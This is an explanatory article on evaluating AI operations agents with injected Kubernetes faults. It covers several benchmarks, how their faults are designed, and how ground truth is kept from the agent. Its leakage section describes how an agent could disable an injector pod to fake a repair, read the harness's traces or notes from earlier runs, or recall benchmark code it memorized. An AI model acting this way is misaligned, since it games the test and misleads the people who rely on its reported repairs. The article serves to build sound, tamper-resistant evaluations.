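# Testing operations agents with injected faults, hidden answers and checks on the live system

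## What does it mean to test an operations agent by breaking a system on purpose?

An operations agent is an AI system that looks after running computer services. It observes a service, works out why the service is misbehaving, and makes a change to fix it. Engineers call this work site reliability engineering (SRE), so many researchers call such a system an "SRE agent". One way to test an agent is to put a defect into a working system on purpose (fault injection), hide the record of the defect from the agent, and then check the system to see whether the defect is gone. The harness is the software that sets up the system, injects the fault, runs the agent and scores the result.

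Operations work involves much more than repair. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how an on-call engineer receives a stream of alerts, many of them noisy or redundant. The engineer has to decide whether there is an incident, which symptoms belong together, and what changed. The engineer then chooses a remedy, which may be to return to an earlier version (a rollback), change a setting, or write new code that corrects the old. Afterward, someone has to confirm that the service has recovered. Users are getting errors throughout this process.

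Operations agents vary a lot in how much they may do alone. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 operations systems that use language models. Fourteen only processed evidence or gave advice, six could run their own queries but not change anything, and two could act on the service. Testing repair makes sense only if the agent has permission to change things, so a test harness grants that permission inside a system that nobody depends on.

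### What the agent works on

A large online service is usually a set of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over the network. The demonstration applications in SRE-Marathon have 11, 20 and 41 of them. A user's click can pass through many microservices, so a problem often shows up far from where it began. Zhao and colleagues point out that retries and queues can make an affected downstream component look less healthy than the one that started the problem.

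Each program runs in a container, a package that holds the program and the files it needs. Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. The smallest unit it starts and stops is a pod, which contains one or more containers. A deployment is a standing instruction to keep a certain number of identical pods running a certain version of a program. The configuration for all this includes environment variables, memory limits, port numbers and database addresses. Engineers and agents read and change most of it with a command-line tool called kubectl.

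Kubernetes also repairs some things by itself. Its controllers keep comparing the cluster's actual state with the stored desired state and correct any difference, so if a pod fails, a new one replaces it. Some injected faults therefore disappear without any help from the agent. Others survive every restart because the wrong value is part of the desired state, so the controllers keep restoring it.

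The agent sees all this through telemetry, the data a running system produces. Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as requests per second or memory in use. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run. A trace follows one request through the services it touches and records the time it spent in each. An alert is a message sent when a rule about these signals is met; SRE-Marathon has 44 such rules. Telemetry always gives an incomplete picture, since systems keep only a sample of traces, some programs log too little, and clocks on different machines are out of sync.

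Operations agents use most of their tool calls to inspect the system. In *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 90 repair problems on live clusters, between 60% and 72% of the tested agents' tool calls were kubectl commands that only read the system's state. The agents ran roughly 19 to 28 of these commands before they changed anything.

### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, following a taxonomy that Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr published in 2004. Zhao and colleagues define a fault as a condition capable of producing incorrect behaviour, an error as the incorrect internal state that results, and a failure as a departure of the delivered service from its specification. A symptom is whatever an observer can see of the error.

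For example, in one SREGym fault, the harness sets the wrong network port for the user service of a social-network application. (A port is the number that directs a connection to the right program on a machine.) The service's program is intact, but calls no longer reach it, so requests that need it fail.

Here the fault is one wrong number in the configuration. The error is the resulting state of the system, in which calls go to a port where no useful service responds. The failure is the page that does not load. An agent that starts from the failure has to work backwards, probably using a rising error rate in the metrics and using traces that all stop at the same point.

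In real incidents it can be hard to say which condition deserves to be called the cause. Zhao and colleagues settle on the earliest condition in the causal chain on which an operator could have acted, which makes the answer depend partly on who the operator is and what that person controls. An injected fault avoids most of this argument, because the harness put the condition there. (How to inject a fault so that it has a real fix is a craft of its own.)

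The distinction between fault and symptom also applies to remedies. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a new release of a payment service that keeps objects in memory without limit. Memory fills up, the program stalls while it tries to free some, payments slow down, the checkout service retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further. Restarting a pod may reduce the delays for a while. This is a mitigation, an action that restores service whether or not the fault is gone. Rolling back the release is a repair because it removes the fault, but recovery is complete only once response times and downstream queues have returned to an acceptable state. Researchers do not always use the terms this way. Clark and colleagues, for instance, use "mitigation" for everything the agent does to correct the problem, and their check covers both the fault and the health of the system.

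Ground truth is the harness's record of what it injected, where, and what counts as repaired. In the wrong-port example, the record lists the user service and the misconfigured port. An oracle is the procedure that decides whether a diagnosis or repair is correct. A probe is a single check on the system, such as a test request or a reading of one configuration value. An oracle often combines several probes.

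### Once through the loop

Clark and colleagues write a test problem as P = (E, I, F, O). E is the system environment, I the interface through which the agent observes and acts, F the set of injected faults, and O a pair of oracles, one for the diagnosis and one for the mitigation. A test built from these parts follows broadly the same sequence across live benchmarks.

The harness first deploys the application, sends it artificial user traffic, and makes sure it is healthy. Without this step, nobody could tell an injected failure from a bad installation. The harness then injects the fault. In the example, it changes the port, and requests to the user service begin to fail.

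The agent then receives its tools and usually a statement that there is an incident to resolve, but not the ground truth. In SREGym, it has 1,800 seconds and makes two submissions. The first is a diagnosis in ordinary language. The second only signals that the agent has finished its repairs, which prompts the harness to inspect the system.

Designs differ most in how they inspect the system. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026) presents a harness called agent-breakage. Each of its scenario files lists conditions for "fixed" and separate conditions for "regressed", which means that something outside the fault got worse during the run. If a condition has a time window, it counts only if it holds continuously for the whole window. Without the window, a single good reading from a flapping service would pass for a repair.

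The last step is clean-up. In agent-breakage, each injector supplies its own undo step, which the harness runs at the end of the scenario. Because an undo step also makes the service healthy again, Tian and colleagues credit an agent only with interventions it completed before the harness removed the fault. They also tested every fault in advance and added it to their catalogue only if the injection reproduced the intended failure and the system recovered afterwards.

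Some harnesses add a no-action run, in which the same application goes through the same schedule of faults with no agent at work. In SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues measure harm to users against this run. They add up the traffic that met errors or long delays while an agent was in charge, then divide by the same quantity from the no-action run. A result above 100% means users would have been better off if the agent had done nothing.

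### Why "resolved" is only a claim

A coding agent can change a program, run the test suite, and see within seconds or minutes whether the change worked. Odmark and colleagues think that this quick, factual signal underlies most of the published progress in AI software engineering, and that operations has no equivalent. The closest substitutes are cautious ways of releasing software, such as a canary rollout, which sends a new version to a small share of users first. These show that something has already gone wrong, but they don't let an agent attempt a fix in eight copies of the system and keep the attempt that works.

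Odmark and colleagues overstate a real contrast between coding and operations when they call a passing test overwhelming evidence of correctness. SRE-Marathon includes code patches that Tian and colleagues chose because they pass the service's unit tests but still contain a defect. Even so, a coding agent has tests that somebody wrote beforehand, and they are easy to run and right often enough to guide its work. A fault-injection harness provides the same kind of check for operations, but it takes more work because somebody has to decide in advance what "repaired" means for each fault and how to observe it.

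Without such a check, the only evidence of a repair may be the agent's own report, which can be wrong even if the agent isn't being dishonest. Suppose the agent corrects the port in one place, Kubernetes accepts the change, and the agent writes that it has resolved the incident. If the callers take the port number from somewhere else, their requests will keep failing. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that a successful response from an interface shows only that the interface accepted the command, not that the service recovered. The central technical problem of this kind of testing is how a harness can establish that the service recovered.

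### What each kind of test can score

Injecting faults into a live system takes more resources than any other way of testing an operations agent. The example of the wrong port shows what each of the other methods leaves out.

A question-and-answer test could include the question "What might cause connections to a healthy service to fail?" A model that lists a wrong port among the possible causes shows knowledge of the field, but it doesn't have to find the bad port among dozens of services.

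In a test with recorded telemetry, the agent receives the metrics, logs and traces of a past or staged incident and must name the responsible component. OpenRCA, by Zhao and colleagues, contains 335 failures and more than 68 gigabytes of such data, and the best solve rate in its original publication was 11.34%. Tests on recordings are easy to repeat, and every agent sees the same evidence. But an agent that correctly names the port can't then change it, so these tests can score a diagnosis but not a repair.

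Testers need a system that reacts to the agent's changes to see whether a change worked, whether it broke something else, and how long users had to wait. However, no two runs of such a system are quite alike, and researchers disagree about whether the benefits justify this variation when a test covers only diagnosis.

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to whether it uses a live system or a fixed incident. ITBench is a framework with live environments, while Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* tests root-cause analysis from offline snapshots of incidents, so a score "on ITBench" may or may not involve a repair. Specialists also classify benchmarks differently. Zhao and colleagues list a benchmark called ORCA-bench as a live system, while Tian and colleagues put it among those that present a fixed incident through simulated tools or a recorded window.

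### From chaos engineering to SRE-Marathon

Operators were breaking their own systems on purpose before there were agents to test. This practice, called chaos engineering, tests whether a system can withstand damage. Tools such as Chaos Mesh, LitmusChaos and Gremlin support it by injecting faults, such as killing pods or delaying network traffic. Odmark and colleagues observe that chaos engineering and agent evaluation developed separately. Their different purposes affect which faults are useful. If a service heals itself in ten seconds, a chaos engineer counts that as a success, but the fault is no use for testing an agent because nothing remains to repair.

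In Microsoft's *AIOpsLab*, Chen, Shetty and colleagues combined a fault injector, a generator of user traffic and a telemetry collector with an orchestrator, a program that passes the agent's commands to the cluster and evaluates its final answer. They set separate tasks for detection, localization, root-cause analysis and mitigation. According to the project page, the first paper on the idea was accepted in October 2024 and the code became public that December.

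*ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) followed, and also covered security compliance and the control of cloud spending. It reported that agents using the best models of the time resolved 11.4% of the reliability scenarios.

By May 2026 the older problems had become fairly easy. Clark and colleagues carried 34 problems over from AIOpsLab and ITBench into SREGym, and the best agent on these mitigated 83.3% of them when the harness added no distractions. The agents and checks had changed along with the models, so this result doesn't cleanly measure progress, but it does explain why SREGym adds faults in disks and operating-system kernels, failures with several simultaneous causes, and temporary disturbances unrelated to the fault. Clark and colleagues also score diagnosis and mitigation in the same run, arguing that one affects the other in a real incident.

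SREGym still gives the agent one incident at a time. SRE-Marathon, from September 2026, injects about sixty faults over an hour, with as many as eleven active at once. Many of them arrive as changes to code or configuration. Nobody tells the agent that an incident has begun. It runs every two minutes, reads the accumulated alerts and decides what to do. The best of the ten methods that Tian and colleagues tried scored 41.3 out of 100, almost all of it for grouping alerts and locating faults. Averaged over the three applications, no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were still active.

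## How is a fault injected so that it has a known cause and a real fix?

A low repair score counts against an agent only if somebody in its place could have repaired the faults. Breaking a service is easy, but it is harder to ensure that the exact cause is on record, the intended failure appears, and a fix exists within the agent's permissions. Benchmark builders have developed fairly strict procedures for injecting such faults, though they disagree about which faults belong in a test.

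### Where the fault goes in

The simplest method is to edit configuration. Engineers describe an application's desired state to Kubernetes in text files called manifests, and a harness can change a single value in one of them. In one SREGym problem, a satellite-orbit simulator writes to a database called TiDB, which another program manages. Kubernetes starts that program's container from a stored package called an image. Clark and colleagues misspell the image's name by adding an "r" to "operator". Kubernetes finds no image under that name, so the pod never starts. The wrong port in the user service is the same sort of fault, and an agent can repair either one by restoring the right value. Clark and colleagues want injected mistakes to look like ones that engineers make, so they avoid randomly generated values.

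A harness can also deploy a buggy version of a program. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, a benchmark of 754 diagnosis cases, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) altered services to drop a parameter, return a wrong value, leak memory or run a pointless loop, then packaged the altered code as a new image. In one case, they added a three-second sleep to the function that lists a shop's products, which raised the service's 90th-percentile response time from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. An agent could fix this by returning to the previous image or, if it had access to the source, by deleting the sleep.

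Other faults are injected below the application. Programs use system calls to have the operating system read files or open connections. SREGym uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel, to make chosen calls fail. It also uses dm-dust, a kernel module that makes chosen sectors of a disk behave as if they were damaged. In SREGym's disk problem, file-reading calls on one machine fail intermittently, and the MongoDB databases there crash with an input/output error. The manifests and application code are correct. An agent can't replace a disk, so the practical fix is presumably to move the databases to a healthy machine.

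Load surges need more care, because an overload caused only by extra traffic ends when the harness turns the traffic down. Clark and colleagues avoid this by using metastable failures, in which a brief disturbance pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the disturbance ends. They give a hotel-booking application a connection timeout of 50 milliseconds and allow 30 retries, raise the load to 3,000 requests per second, and then briefly stress the processors. The requests time out together and the programs retry them together, which keeps the system overloaded.

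Each metastable problem combines a fault in the application's settings with a limit on processor or memory use. The intended fix includes lifting the limit and restarting the application. In some runs, agents instead restored service by correcting the settings and restarting, so a fault's designer may not foresee every fix.

Network delay and packet loss are easy to inject, since standard tools can hold back or discard packets. SREGym treats them as background noise, along with brief pod failures and competition for a machine's resources. During noisy runs, the harness injects two such disturbances every five minutes, and each ends on its own after two minutes. The agent is supposed to recognize that they are not the incident.

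SREGym has 47 basic fault types and can inject them into 139 services across five applications. After excluding combinations that make no sense, Clark and colleagues count 3,623 viable pairs of a fault and a target. Most of these come from pairing the same 25 generic Kubernetes faults with each of 139 pods, which gives 3,475 pairs. Faults in the kernel or the machine account for only nine. The 90 curated problems use about 2.5% of the viable pairs, and Clark and colleagues have validated only these problems from end to end.

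### Defects and symptoms

Clark and colleagues' rule for choosing faults is to inject defects rather than symptoms. Chaos-engineering tools mostly produce symptoms, such as killed pods, dropped packets and slowed processors. Suppose a harness uses such a tool to drop all packets to the user service. Users see much the same failure as with the wrong port, but the agent can check every port, manifest and line of code without finding a mistake, because there isn't one. The only fix may be to stop the tool, which isn't part of operating the service.

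Clark and colleagues count several other benchmarks that break this rule. MicroRemed, a benchmark of repairs to microservices, takes all its faults from Chaos Mesh. Cloud-OpsBench draws on a similar tool called ChaosBlade, and 6 of ITBench's 36 reliability scenarios are built around a Chaos Mesh schedule. These figures come from a competitor, and the criticism applies to only a small part of Cloud-OpsBench. In that benchmark, Wang and colleagues use ChaosBlade only for processor load, network delay and packet loss. These faults are in the performance category, which has 76 of the 754 cases. They create the other faults with kubectl commands or altered code.

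Cloud-OpsBench also tests only diagnosis, so a fault without a fix matters less there. Such a fault can still be very hard to diagnose. On TrainTicket, the larger of the benchmark's two applications, the hardest cases are ChaosBlade faults in which the pods look healthy and the injection leaves no explicit clue. Six of the eleven models that Wang and colleagues tested got none of these right, and the best got 29%. It is hard to tell how much of this failure is due to the agents' weakness and how much to missing evidence.

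The line between defects and symptoms is also less clear than the rule suggests. An injector also produces SREGym's failing system calls and damaged disk sectors. Clark and colleagues count these as real defects, and real disks do fail this way, but real networks also lose packets. It is more useful to ask whether the agent can restore service from inside the system while the injector is still active. If it can, the fault tests something that engineers do.

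The best argument for keeping outages and network faults is that on-call engineers often have to mitigate failures they can't repair, because the broken part belongs to another team or company. They can send traffic elsewhere, add copies of a service or switch off a feature. In a 2022 study of one large cloud service, Ghosh and colleagues found that failures of dependencies, infrastructure, databases and networks made up 42.7% of high-severity incidents. SRE-Marathon takes its mix of faults from this study. It runs one of its applications in two zones with duplicate services, so a component can fail in one zone without taking down the whole application, and an agent can mitigate the outage without repairing the component.

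Tian and colleagues label 273 of SRE-Marathon's 700 faults "chaos test", which is misleading because many of them have a real fix. Of the 273, 143 are deployment errors, such as a bad image tag or a service scaled down to zero copies, which an agent can correct in the desired state. Another 42 are authentication failures, such as a denied permission. The other 88 are failures of dependencies, infrastructure, databases and networks, and some of these also have a definite fix. For example, if a network policy (a Kubernetes rule about which pods may communicate) isolates a service, an administrator could delete the policy.

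A fault can have a real fix that the agent cannot apply. SRE-Marathon's configuration tool can change only Deployments, Services and ConfigMaps (files of settings), and none of the other tools edits network policies, so the agent may be unable to repair a fault in a network policy. Benchmark designers should check that the agent's tools can fix each fault, since otherwise a failed repair may reflect only a missing permission.

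### Faults that arrive as code changes

Many production incidents begin with a released change, so Tian and colleagues write SRE-Marathon's code and configuration changes by hand to imitate this. For a code fault, they start from a service's source code and design a new feature or a reorganization of the code that looks reasonable but causes a defect as a side effect, because it makes a wrong assumption about existing data, callers or dependencies.

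In one example, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so it rejects every valid price below one dollar. In another, new code looks up database fields by name while the existing code still supplies them by position, so the queries fail. Each patch passes the unit tests and lint (an automatic check of source code for suspicious patterns). Tian and colleagues also make sure ordinary requests reach the defective code, and they reject any change that fails only on an input invented for the benchmark.

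Some configuration faults change a value written directly in a manifest, such as a port, a memory limit or the address of a database. Sometimes the harness changes only one side of a connection, so that traffic goes to a new port while the destination still listens on the old one. Tian and colleagues classify faults by what is wrong rather than how it was introduced, so a code patch whose only defect is a bad setting counts as a configuration fault.

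Change-driven faults, unlike killed pods or dropped packets, give the agent a realistic choice of repairs. The agent can roll the service back, which also removes the new feature, or write a patch that keeps the feature and corrects the defect. The harness sends the bad change through the same build and release pipeline that the agent can use for its own patch.

These faults also take a lot of work to create. SRE-Marathon has 263 hand-written code and configuration changes of this kind. Each needs a plausible purpose, a defect that passes the existing tests, and evidence that it causes the intended failure.

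### SRE-Marathon's admission test

Tian and colleagues run the admission test for each change on a live deployment. They apply the change while artificial users send the normal test traffic, and compare the five minutes before it with the five minutes after. Every fault comes with an error message that the defect should produce. This message must be absent before the change and present afterwards, in the changed service or in one that depends directly on it. The application as a whole must keep serving requests.

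The fault must also be noticeable. It has to cause an average of at least four server errors per minute, at least ten new error log entries per minute, or a restart of a service instance. Tian and colleagues don't use these thresholds to measure harm to users, since one failed request can produce several log entries.

An error message alone doesn't show that the patched code is running, because a release can stall and leave the old version in place. For a code fault, Tian and colleagues check that text introduced by the patch appears in the new image and in no earlier one. For a configuration fault, they check the deployed value and confirm that the service can still start and report itself ready. They then restore the setting and repeat the whole test, and count only the second observation as evidence. The repetition presumably guards against a coincidence, such as an unrelated error in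 the same five minutes.

In the last step, the orchestrator, the program that injects and removes faults during a run, applies the fault and then reverses it. The reversal must restore the original image or setting, make the service ready again, let requests through and clear the error message. In the two-zone application, the other site must be unaffected. This step is the best evidence that the fault has a real fix, because it shows that undoing the recorded change alone makes the service healthy.

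Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. They examine each fault alone and for five minutes, so another active fault may later hide it, and some of its effects may take longer to appear. The screening also favours noisy faults. A change that charged customers the wrong price without logging any error would not get into the catalogue, although it could cost a real shop more than a crash.

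### Cloud-OpsBench's loop of planning, injecting and verifying

Wang and colleagues automated much of this work with language models. They collected faults from the Kubernetes documentation, developer forums and academic papers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro turned these sources into structured entries, each with a causal mechanism, the expected failure at the faulty component, the symptoms that might appear elsewhere, and a template for reproducing the fault. The templates use variables in place of specific service names. A language model checked the entries for consistency, and then people experienced in operating such systems judged whether the causes made sense and were reproducible.

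Three agents then turn each template into a test case. The Generator writes a plan for a particular application, with the preconditions, the target, the order of operations and a list of statements that should be true once the fault is active. The Executor restores the cluster to a clean deployment, sets up the preconditions and confirms that the application is healthy before it injects the fault. For a user-facing service, this health check includes a successful end-to-end request.

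The Verifier examines the cluster's state, events, logs, metrics and connections. It accepts the case if the faulty condition is active at the target, the expected local failure has appeared, and any symptom that the plan predicted elsewhere has appeared too. This often goes wrong for reasons that are easy to miss in a written plan. Wang and colleagues give the example of marking one machine as unavailable for new pods in order to cause a scheduling failure. If another machine has room, Kubernetes puts the pod there and nothing fails. (Faults that disappear in this way come up again later.)

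When a check fails, the Verifier reports what was missing, and the Generator may choose another target or a stronger disturbance. It may not change the fault's mechanism or the criteria for success, because the loop could then pass the check by using an easier fault or a lower standard. The Executor cleans the cluster before every new attempt. After three failed corrections, the pipeline drops the case. It rejected 46 of 800 plans, leaving the 754 cases in the benchmark.

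Once the Verifier accepts a case, the pipeline records the responses of all the diagnostic tools. Agents later investigate this recording and never change the cluster, so the pipeline has no step like SRE-Marathon's tested recovery. It shows that a fault caused a failure, which is enough for a diagnosis benchmark. Reusing these cases to test repairs would also require showing that removing the fault restores the service.

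### What a fault record contains

In SREGym, the ground-truth record for the wrong port is a short piece of code. It names the social-network application, starts the user traffic, and gives the root cause in a sentence. It also specifies the two oracles and calls the injector with the fault type and target service. SRE-Marathon's records have more fields, including the services the fault may affect and the artifact responsible, which is the piece of code or configuration that is wrong. The table applies the fields of both benchmarks to the wrong port.

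| Field | Entry for the wrong port | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Application and traffic | Social-network application with artificial users | Recreates the conditions |
| Target | User service | Tells the injector where to act |
| Mechanism | Port misconfiguration | Gives the correct diagnosis |
| Changed value | The original port and the wrong one | Allows an exact undo |
| Responsible artifact | The configuration entry that holds the port | Defines what a repair must correct |
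| Affected scope | The user service and the services that need it | Separates the cause from its effects |
| Symptom probe | A request that needs the user service | Detects failure and recovery |
| Recovery procedure | Restore the port and confirm that requests succeed | Cleans up after the run |

The entry for the responsible artifact can be hard to write. In one Cloud-OpsBench case, TrainTicket's login service tries to reach its database on port 34001, but the database is available on port 3306. An engineer could correct the login service's setting or make the database available on port 34001. The second change would reconnect the two but leave an unusual port setting for the next person to find. If the record contains only the words "wrong port", it is unclear whether that change counts as a repair.

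The record should also show what happened during injection, since the planned fault may not have taken effect. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected faults into a different kind of system, applications made of several cooperating AI agents. Each time a fault takes effect, their injector logs its type and location in a separate file. An automatic audit then compares the faulty run with a fault-free run on the same input and looks for the expected difference.

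One of their faults sends a call to the wrong tool. They had to choose a tool that behaves differently from the intended one, because otherwise the fault would change nothing. Another fault adds a delay of about 15 seconds to a message between agents. The measured time ranged from 3 seconds shorter to 26 seconds longer than in the fault-free run, because the receiving agent's working time varies so much. The log shows that the delay was injected, but its effect may be too small to distinguish from that variation.

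### Schedules and undo

SRE-Marathon injects dozens of faults in one test, so Tian and colleagues generate a schedule from a seed, a number that fixes the output of a random-number generator. The orchestrator draws a category of fault, with each category's probability matching its share in Ghosh and colleagues' study, and then draws a fault from that category that suits the application. Faults arrive four times as often at the end of the injection period as at the start. With the same seed and benchmark release, every agent gets the same faults in the same order.

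The orchestrator injects and removes faults between the agent's turns, and the next turn starts only when the changes are in place. Deploying or removing a bad version of a service can take several minutes, and if the agent kept working during that time, some agents would get more chances to act than others. Because of these pauses, a run planned for 90 minutes can take longer, but each method gets the same number of turns.

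Testing every method with the same seed makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't show that the results hold for other seeds. Tian and colleagues ran a simple agent, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, on three schedules for the same application. It scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 out of 100, although the last run also used a different cluster. These differences are larger than many of the gaps between competing methods. The main comparison used the same schedule for every method on a given application, so the ranking might change with another seed.

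The same schedule can also produce different failures. Wang and colleagues point out that the severity of an injected fault depends on the traffic at that moment, where Kubernetes has placed the pods and how many retries are already under way. Their recordings remove this variation.

In SRE-Marathon's main schedule, the orchestrator reverses each fault after four to twelve minutes, using the recovery procedure in its record. This limits how many faults pile up, but it also puts a deadline on the repair. In one run, the fault was a bad image tag, and the correct fix was a rollback. The coding agent Claude Code identified the right service, tried two configuration changes that didn't help, and then submitted a patch that the harness's safety rules blocked. It rolled the service back at minute 52, but the orchestrator removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback had taken effect, so the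 agent got no credit. In a separate set of shorter runs, Tian and colleagues leave every fault in place until the end of the run.

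## How is the answer kept out of the agent's reach?

A fault record contains the faulty service, the wrong value and the steps that undo the damage, so an agent that reads it can repair the system without investigating. Leaving the record out of the agent's prompt isn't enough, because the harness often runs on the same cluster as the application and leaves traces there. The agent may also have notes from an earlier run, or its model may have learned the benchmark's code in training.

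Some traces of a fault are fair evidence, because an engineer in a real incident can also see error messages, recent releases and the previous version of a deployment. A test that hid these would be harder than the real job. A reasonable rule is to hide whatever exists only because the incident is a test. The table applies this rule to nine ways the answer can leak.

| Route | How the answer could leak | Defence |
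|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | The task description names the fault or narrows down the causes | Include only what an on-call engineer would know |
| Names, labels and namespaces | An identifier contains the type of fault | Use neutral or random names |
| Injector processes | The agent lists the cluster's pods and finds the injector | Run the injector where the agent has no access |
| Harness telemetry | Logs or metrics record the injection | Remove the harness's own signals |
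| Source history | A commit message describes the defect | Write plausible messages and add harmless changes |
| Feedback after a submission | A verdict steers the agent to the right answer | Withhold verdicts until the run ends |
| Notes kept between runs | The agent wrote down the answer last time | Erase the notes or change the problems |
| Published benchmark code | The agent finds the root-cause text online | Block web access and keep some problems private |
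| Training data | The model learned the problems in training | Write new faults after the model's training |

### Instructions, names and feedback

Chen and colleagues divide the context of each AIOpsLab problem into two parts. The agent receives a description of the service and the task, instructions for its tools, and access to telemetry. It doesn't receive the settings that define the fault and the artificial traffic.

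A test's name can reveal the answer to the agent. In one example, a program starts a test with the identifier "misconfig_app_hotel_res-mitigation-1", which reveals the type of fault. The program passes the identifier to the orchestrator and not to the agent, so the example itself is safe. But identifiers tend to end up in file paths and log lines, and agents might find one using the shell that AIOpsLab gives them. Random identifiers would prevent this leak with almost no effort.

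Names within the application itself can reveal the answer. The OpenTelemetry demonstration shop, which several benchmarks use, has built-in switches that make parts of it fail. Agent-breakage uses these switches in scenarios with names such as "payment-failure" and "email-memory-leak". If the switches have similar names, an agent can read the answer from the shop's settings.

In Agent-breakage, Odmark and colleagues also include a list of about 24 root-cause categories in the agent's prompt, and a diagnosis outside the list earns no credit. Blind guessing gains little, since the agent would pick the right category about 4% of the time and diagnosis makes up 30% of the score. The list probably helps more by reminding the agent of causes it wouldn't have considered. One category covers failures of the harness itself, so the agent can also work out from the list that it is in a test.

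The list lets a program score a category without interpreting any prose. SRE-Marathon also scores diagnoses by exact match, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a correct cause in different words gets zero. SREGym accepts free text and has a language model compare it with the ground truth. This removes the need for a list, but the model can make mistakes.

Feedback can reveal the answer even if the prompt doesn't. Suppose a fault could be any of 25 types in any of the 28 services of AIOpsLab's social network. An agent with unlimited guesses that learned only whether the whole answer was right might need 700 attempts. If the harness scored the service and the fault type separately, 53 would be enough. SREGym prevents this kind of search by accepting only one diagnosis per run, and it doesn't show the agent whether that diagnosis was right.

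Even a single verdict on the diagnosis would affect the repair, since an agent that learned it was wrong would know to look elsewhere. Clark and colleagues found that agents with a wrong diagnosis still repaired the system in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent, the model and the noise. Some recognized a symptom and applied a standard remedy, while others noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else. The harness need not block feedback about a persisting failure, because a real system would also provide it.

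### The injector and the scorer

According to Clark and colleagues, the fault injectors in AIOpsLab and ITBench run as identifiable pods, which an agent can find and even disable (a false repair). An agent can also learn the answer from the injector without disabling it. Chaos Mesh, which AIOpsLab uses for faults such as pod failures and memory stress, represents each disturbance as a Kubernetes object. An agent with permission to list these objects could see the fault's type and target.

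SREGym hides its injection machinery behind a proxy that agents can't see. Clark and colleagues describe the proxy in only one sentence, so it is hard to judge how well it works. Presumably it handles the agent's requests to Kubernetes and filters the harness's objects out of the replies. Agents can run any kubectl command, including one that lists every pod in the cluster, so a gap in the filter could reveal a lot. SREGym also gives people who build their own tools direct access to the Kubernetes interface, and the filter would have to cover that access too.

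SRE-Marathon, by Tian and colleagues, restricts the agent more tightly, giving it 19 specific tools and no general command line. When a fault doesn't arrive as a code or configuration change, the benchmark injects it from a namespace (a section of the cluster with its own name and permissions) that the agent cannot see. The benchmark also excludes telemetry produced by the fault orchestrator and the rest of the harness, and limits the alert rules to the application's namespaces. If an agent tries to read protected secrets or edit the benchmark's rules, the run loses half its score, even if the harness blocks the attempt. None of the ten methods compared attempted a forbidden operation.

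Coding agents need extra containment because they normally come with a shell and web search. Tian and colleagues disable both. They run OpenAI's coding agent Codex in a fresh container outside the cluster, where it can access only its workspace for that run and a few variables from the harness. Claude Code can use file tools, but only inside its own notes directory.

People who deploy coding agents usually let them use a shell, so a test without one measures a more limited agent than an operations team would probably use. In SREGym, general shell utilities such as grep and Python accounted for 14% to 18% of the tool calls by Claude Code and Codex.

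A scorer on a live system can also reveal the answer through its own checks. If the harness sends test requests only to the faulty service, an agent could notice that only that service's logs contain them. The harness can avoid this by sending the same requests to every service throughout the run, or by making them look like ordinary user traffic.

SREGym runs its faults, noise and oracle probes from one Python service. This makes precise timing easier, but an agent that got into the service might find the answer, the injector and the scorer together. SRE-Marathon records evidence during the run and computes the score afterwards from a sealed copy, so the agent has no score to tamper with during the run. The harness still has to protect the recording.

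Traces of a harness can also mislead an agent. In one SREGym problem, the fault was a setting that made programs clean up their memory too often. The agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and blamed a rule made with tc netem, a Linux tool for simulating slow networks. No such rule existed, but the agent went on to propose fixes for it. Engineers mostly use tc netem for testing, so the agent may have been guessing what a tester would do.

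SRE-Marathon's single-machine setup does contain a rule of this kind, which the harness uses to imitate the distance between two zones. An agent with a shell could find the rule and mistake it for the fault, so hiding the harness removes some false leads as well as real ones.

### Source code and its history

Source history is difficult to handle because engineers legitimately use it as evidence. When a service fails just after a release, the release is a likely cause, so the harness should not hide all recent changes. It should hide only which change is part of the test. That change's commit message should describe the feature it supposedly adds, and its author and format should look like those of other commits.

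The pattern of changes can reveal the answer even when every message is plausible. If the harness releases only bad changes during a run, an agent can blame the latest release without reading the code. A few harmless releases would force it to check the code. They would also make the test more realistic, because most production releases don't cause an incident.

Public source code can also reveal the answer. SRE-Marathon's agents can search and read the code of each service, and Tian and colleagues build the Astronomy Shop from a fork of the public project, a modified copy that contains the seeded defects. Anyone who compared the fork with the original could find the altered lines. An agent without web access can't download the original, but its model may have memorized parts of it.

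### Notes and reports from earlier runs

Many operations agents keep notes, because incidents recur and engineers learn from old ones. Self-Defining Systems' *SDO agents that remember* describes an agent that starts a new session for each phase of its work but keeps a set of files across sessions. The files contain a summary of the application's architecture, a summary of all earlier incidents and a report on each incident.

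Such files would be useful in production, but they can spoil a benchmark that repeats its problems. Clark and colleagues run every SREGym problem three times for each combination of agent and model. If an agent kept its files from the first run, the next two runs would partly test whether it could find its own report. SRE-Marathon reuses its schedules in the main comparison, so complete notes from one run would list most of the answers for the next run on the same application.

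SRE-Marathon agents keep information from one turn to the next because the test simulates a continuous shift. Codex resumes the same conversation at every turn, while Claude Code writes notes in its directory. The harness needs to erase the conversation and the notes between runs. Changing the fault schedule between runs would also help, although an agent could still recognize a fault that appeared in both schedules.

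Before the agent's first tool call, the Agent-breakage harness deliberately adds reports of the most similar past incidents to the agent's context. Each report includes the actions the agent took and an outcome label of resolved, regressed or inconclusive. The harness includes reports of failed attempts because they show what to avoid.

If these reports come from earlier runs of the same scenario, the agent may be reading the answer. Odmark and colleagues describe a similarity threshold, an optional cap on the number of candidates, and a limit on how many reports reach the agent, none of which would exclude reports from the same scenario. They also say that each run changes the collection used by the next, and that more than 30 reports with the same mechanism were available for one scenario, a missing key in a file of stored credentials. The agent therefore probably sees reports of the same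 injected fault, unless the released code has a filter that the paper doesn't mention.

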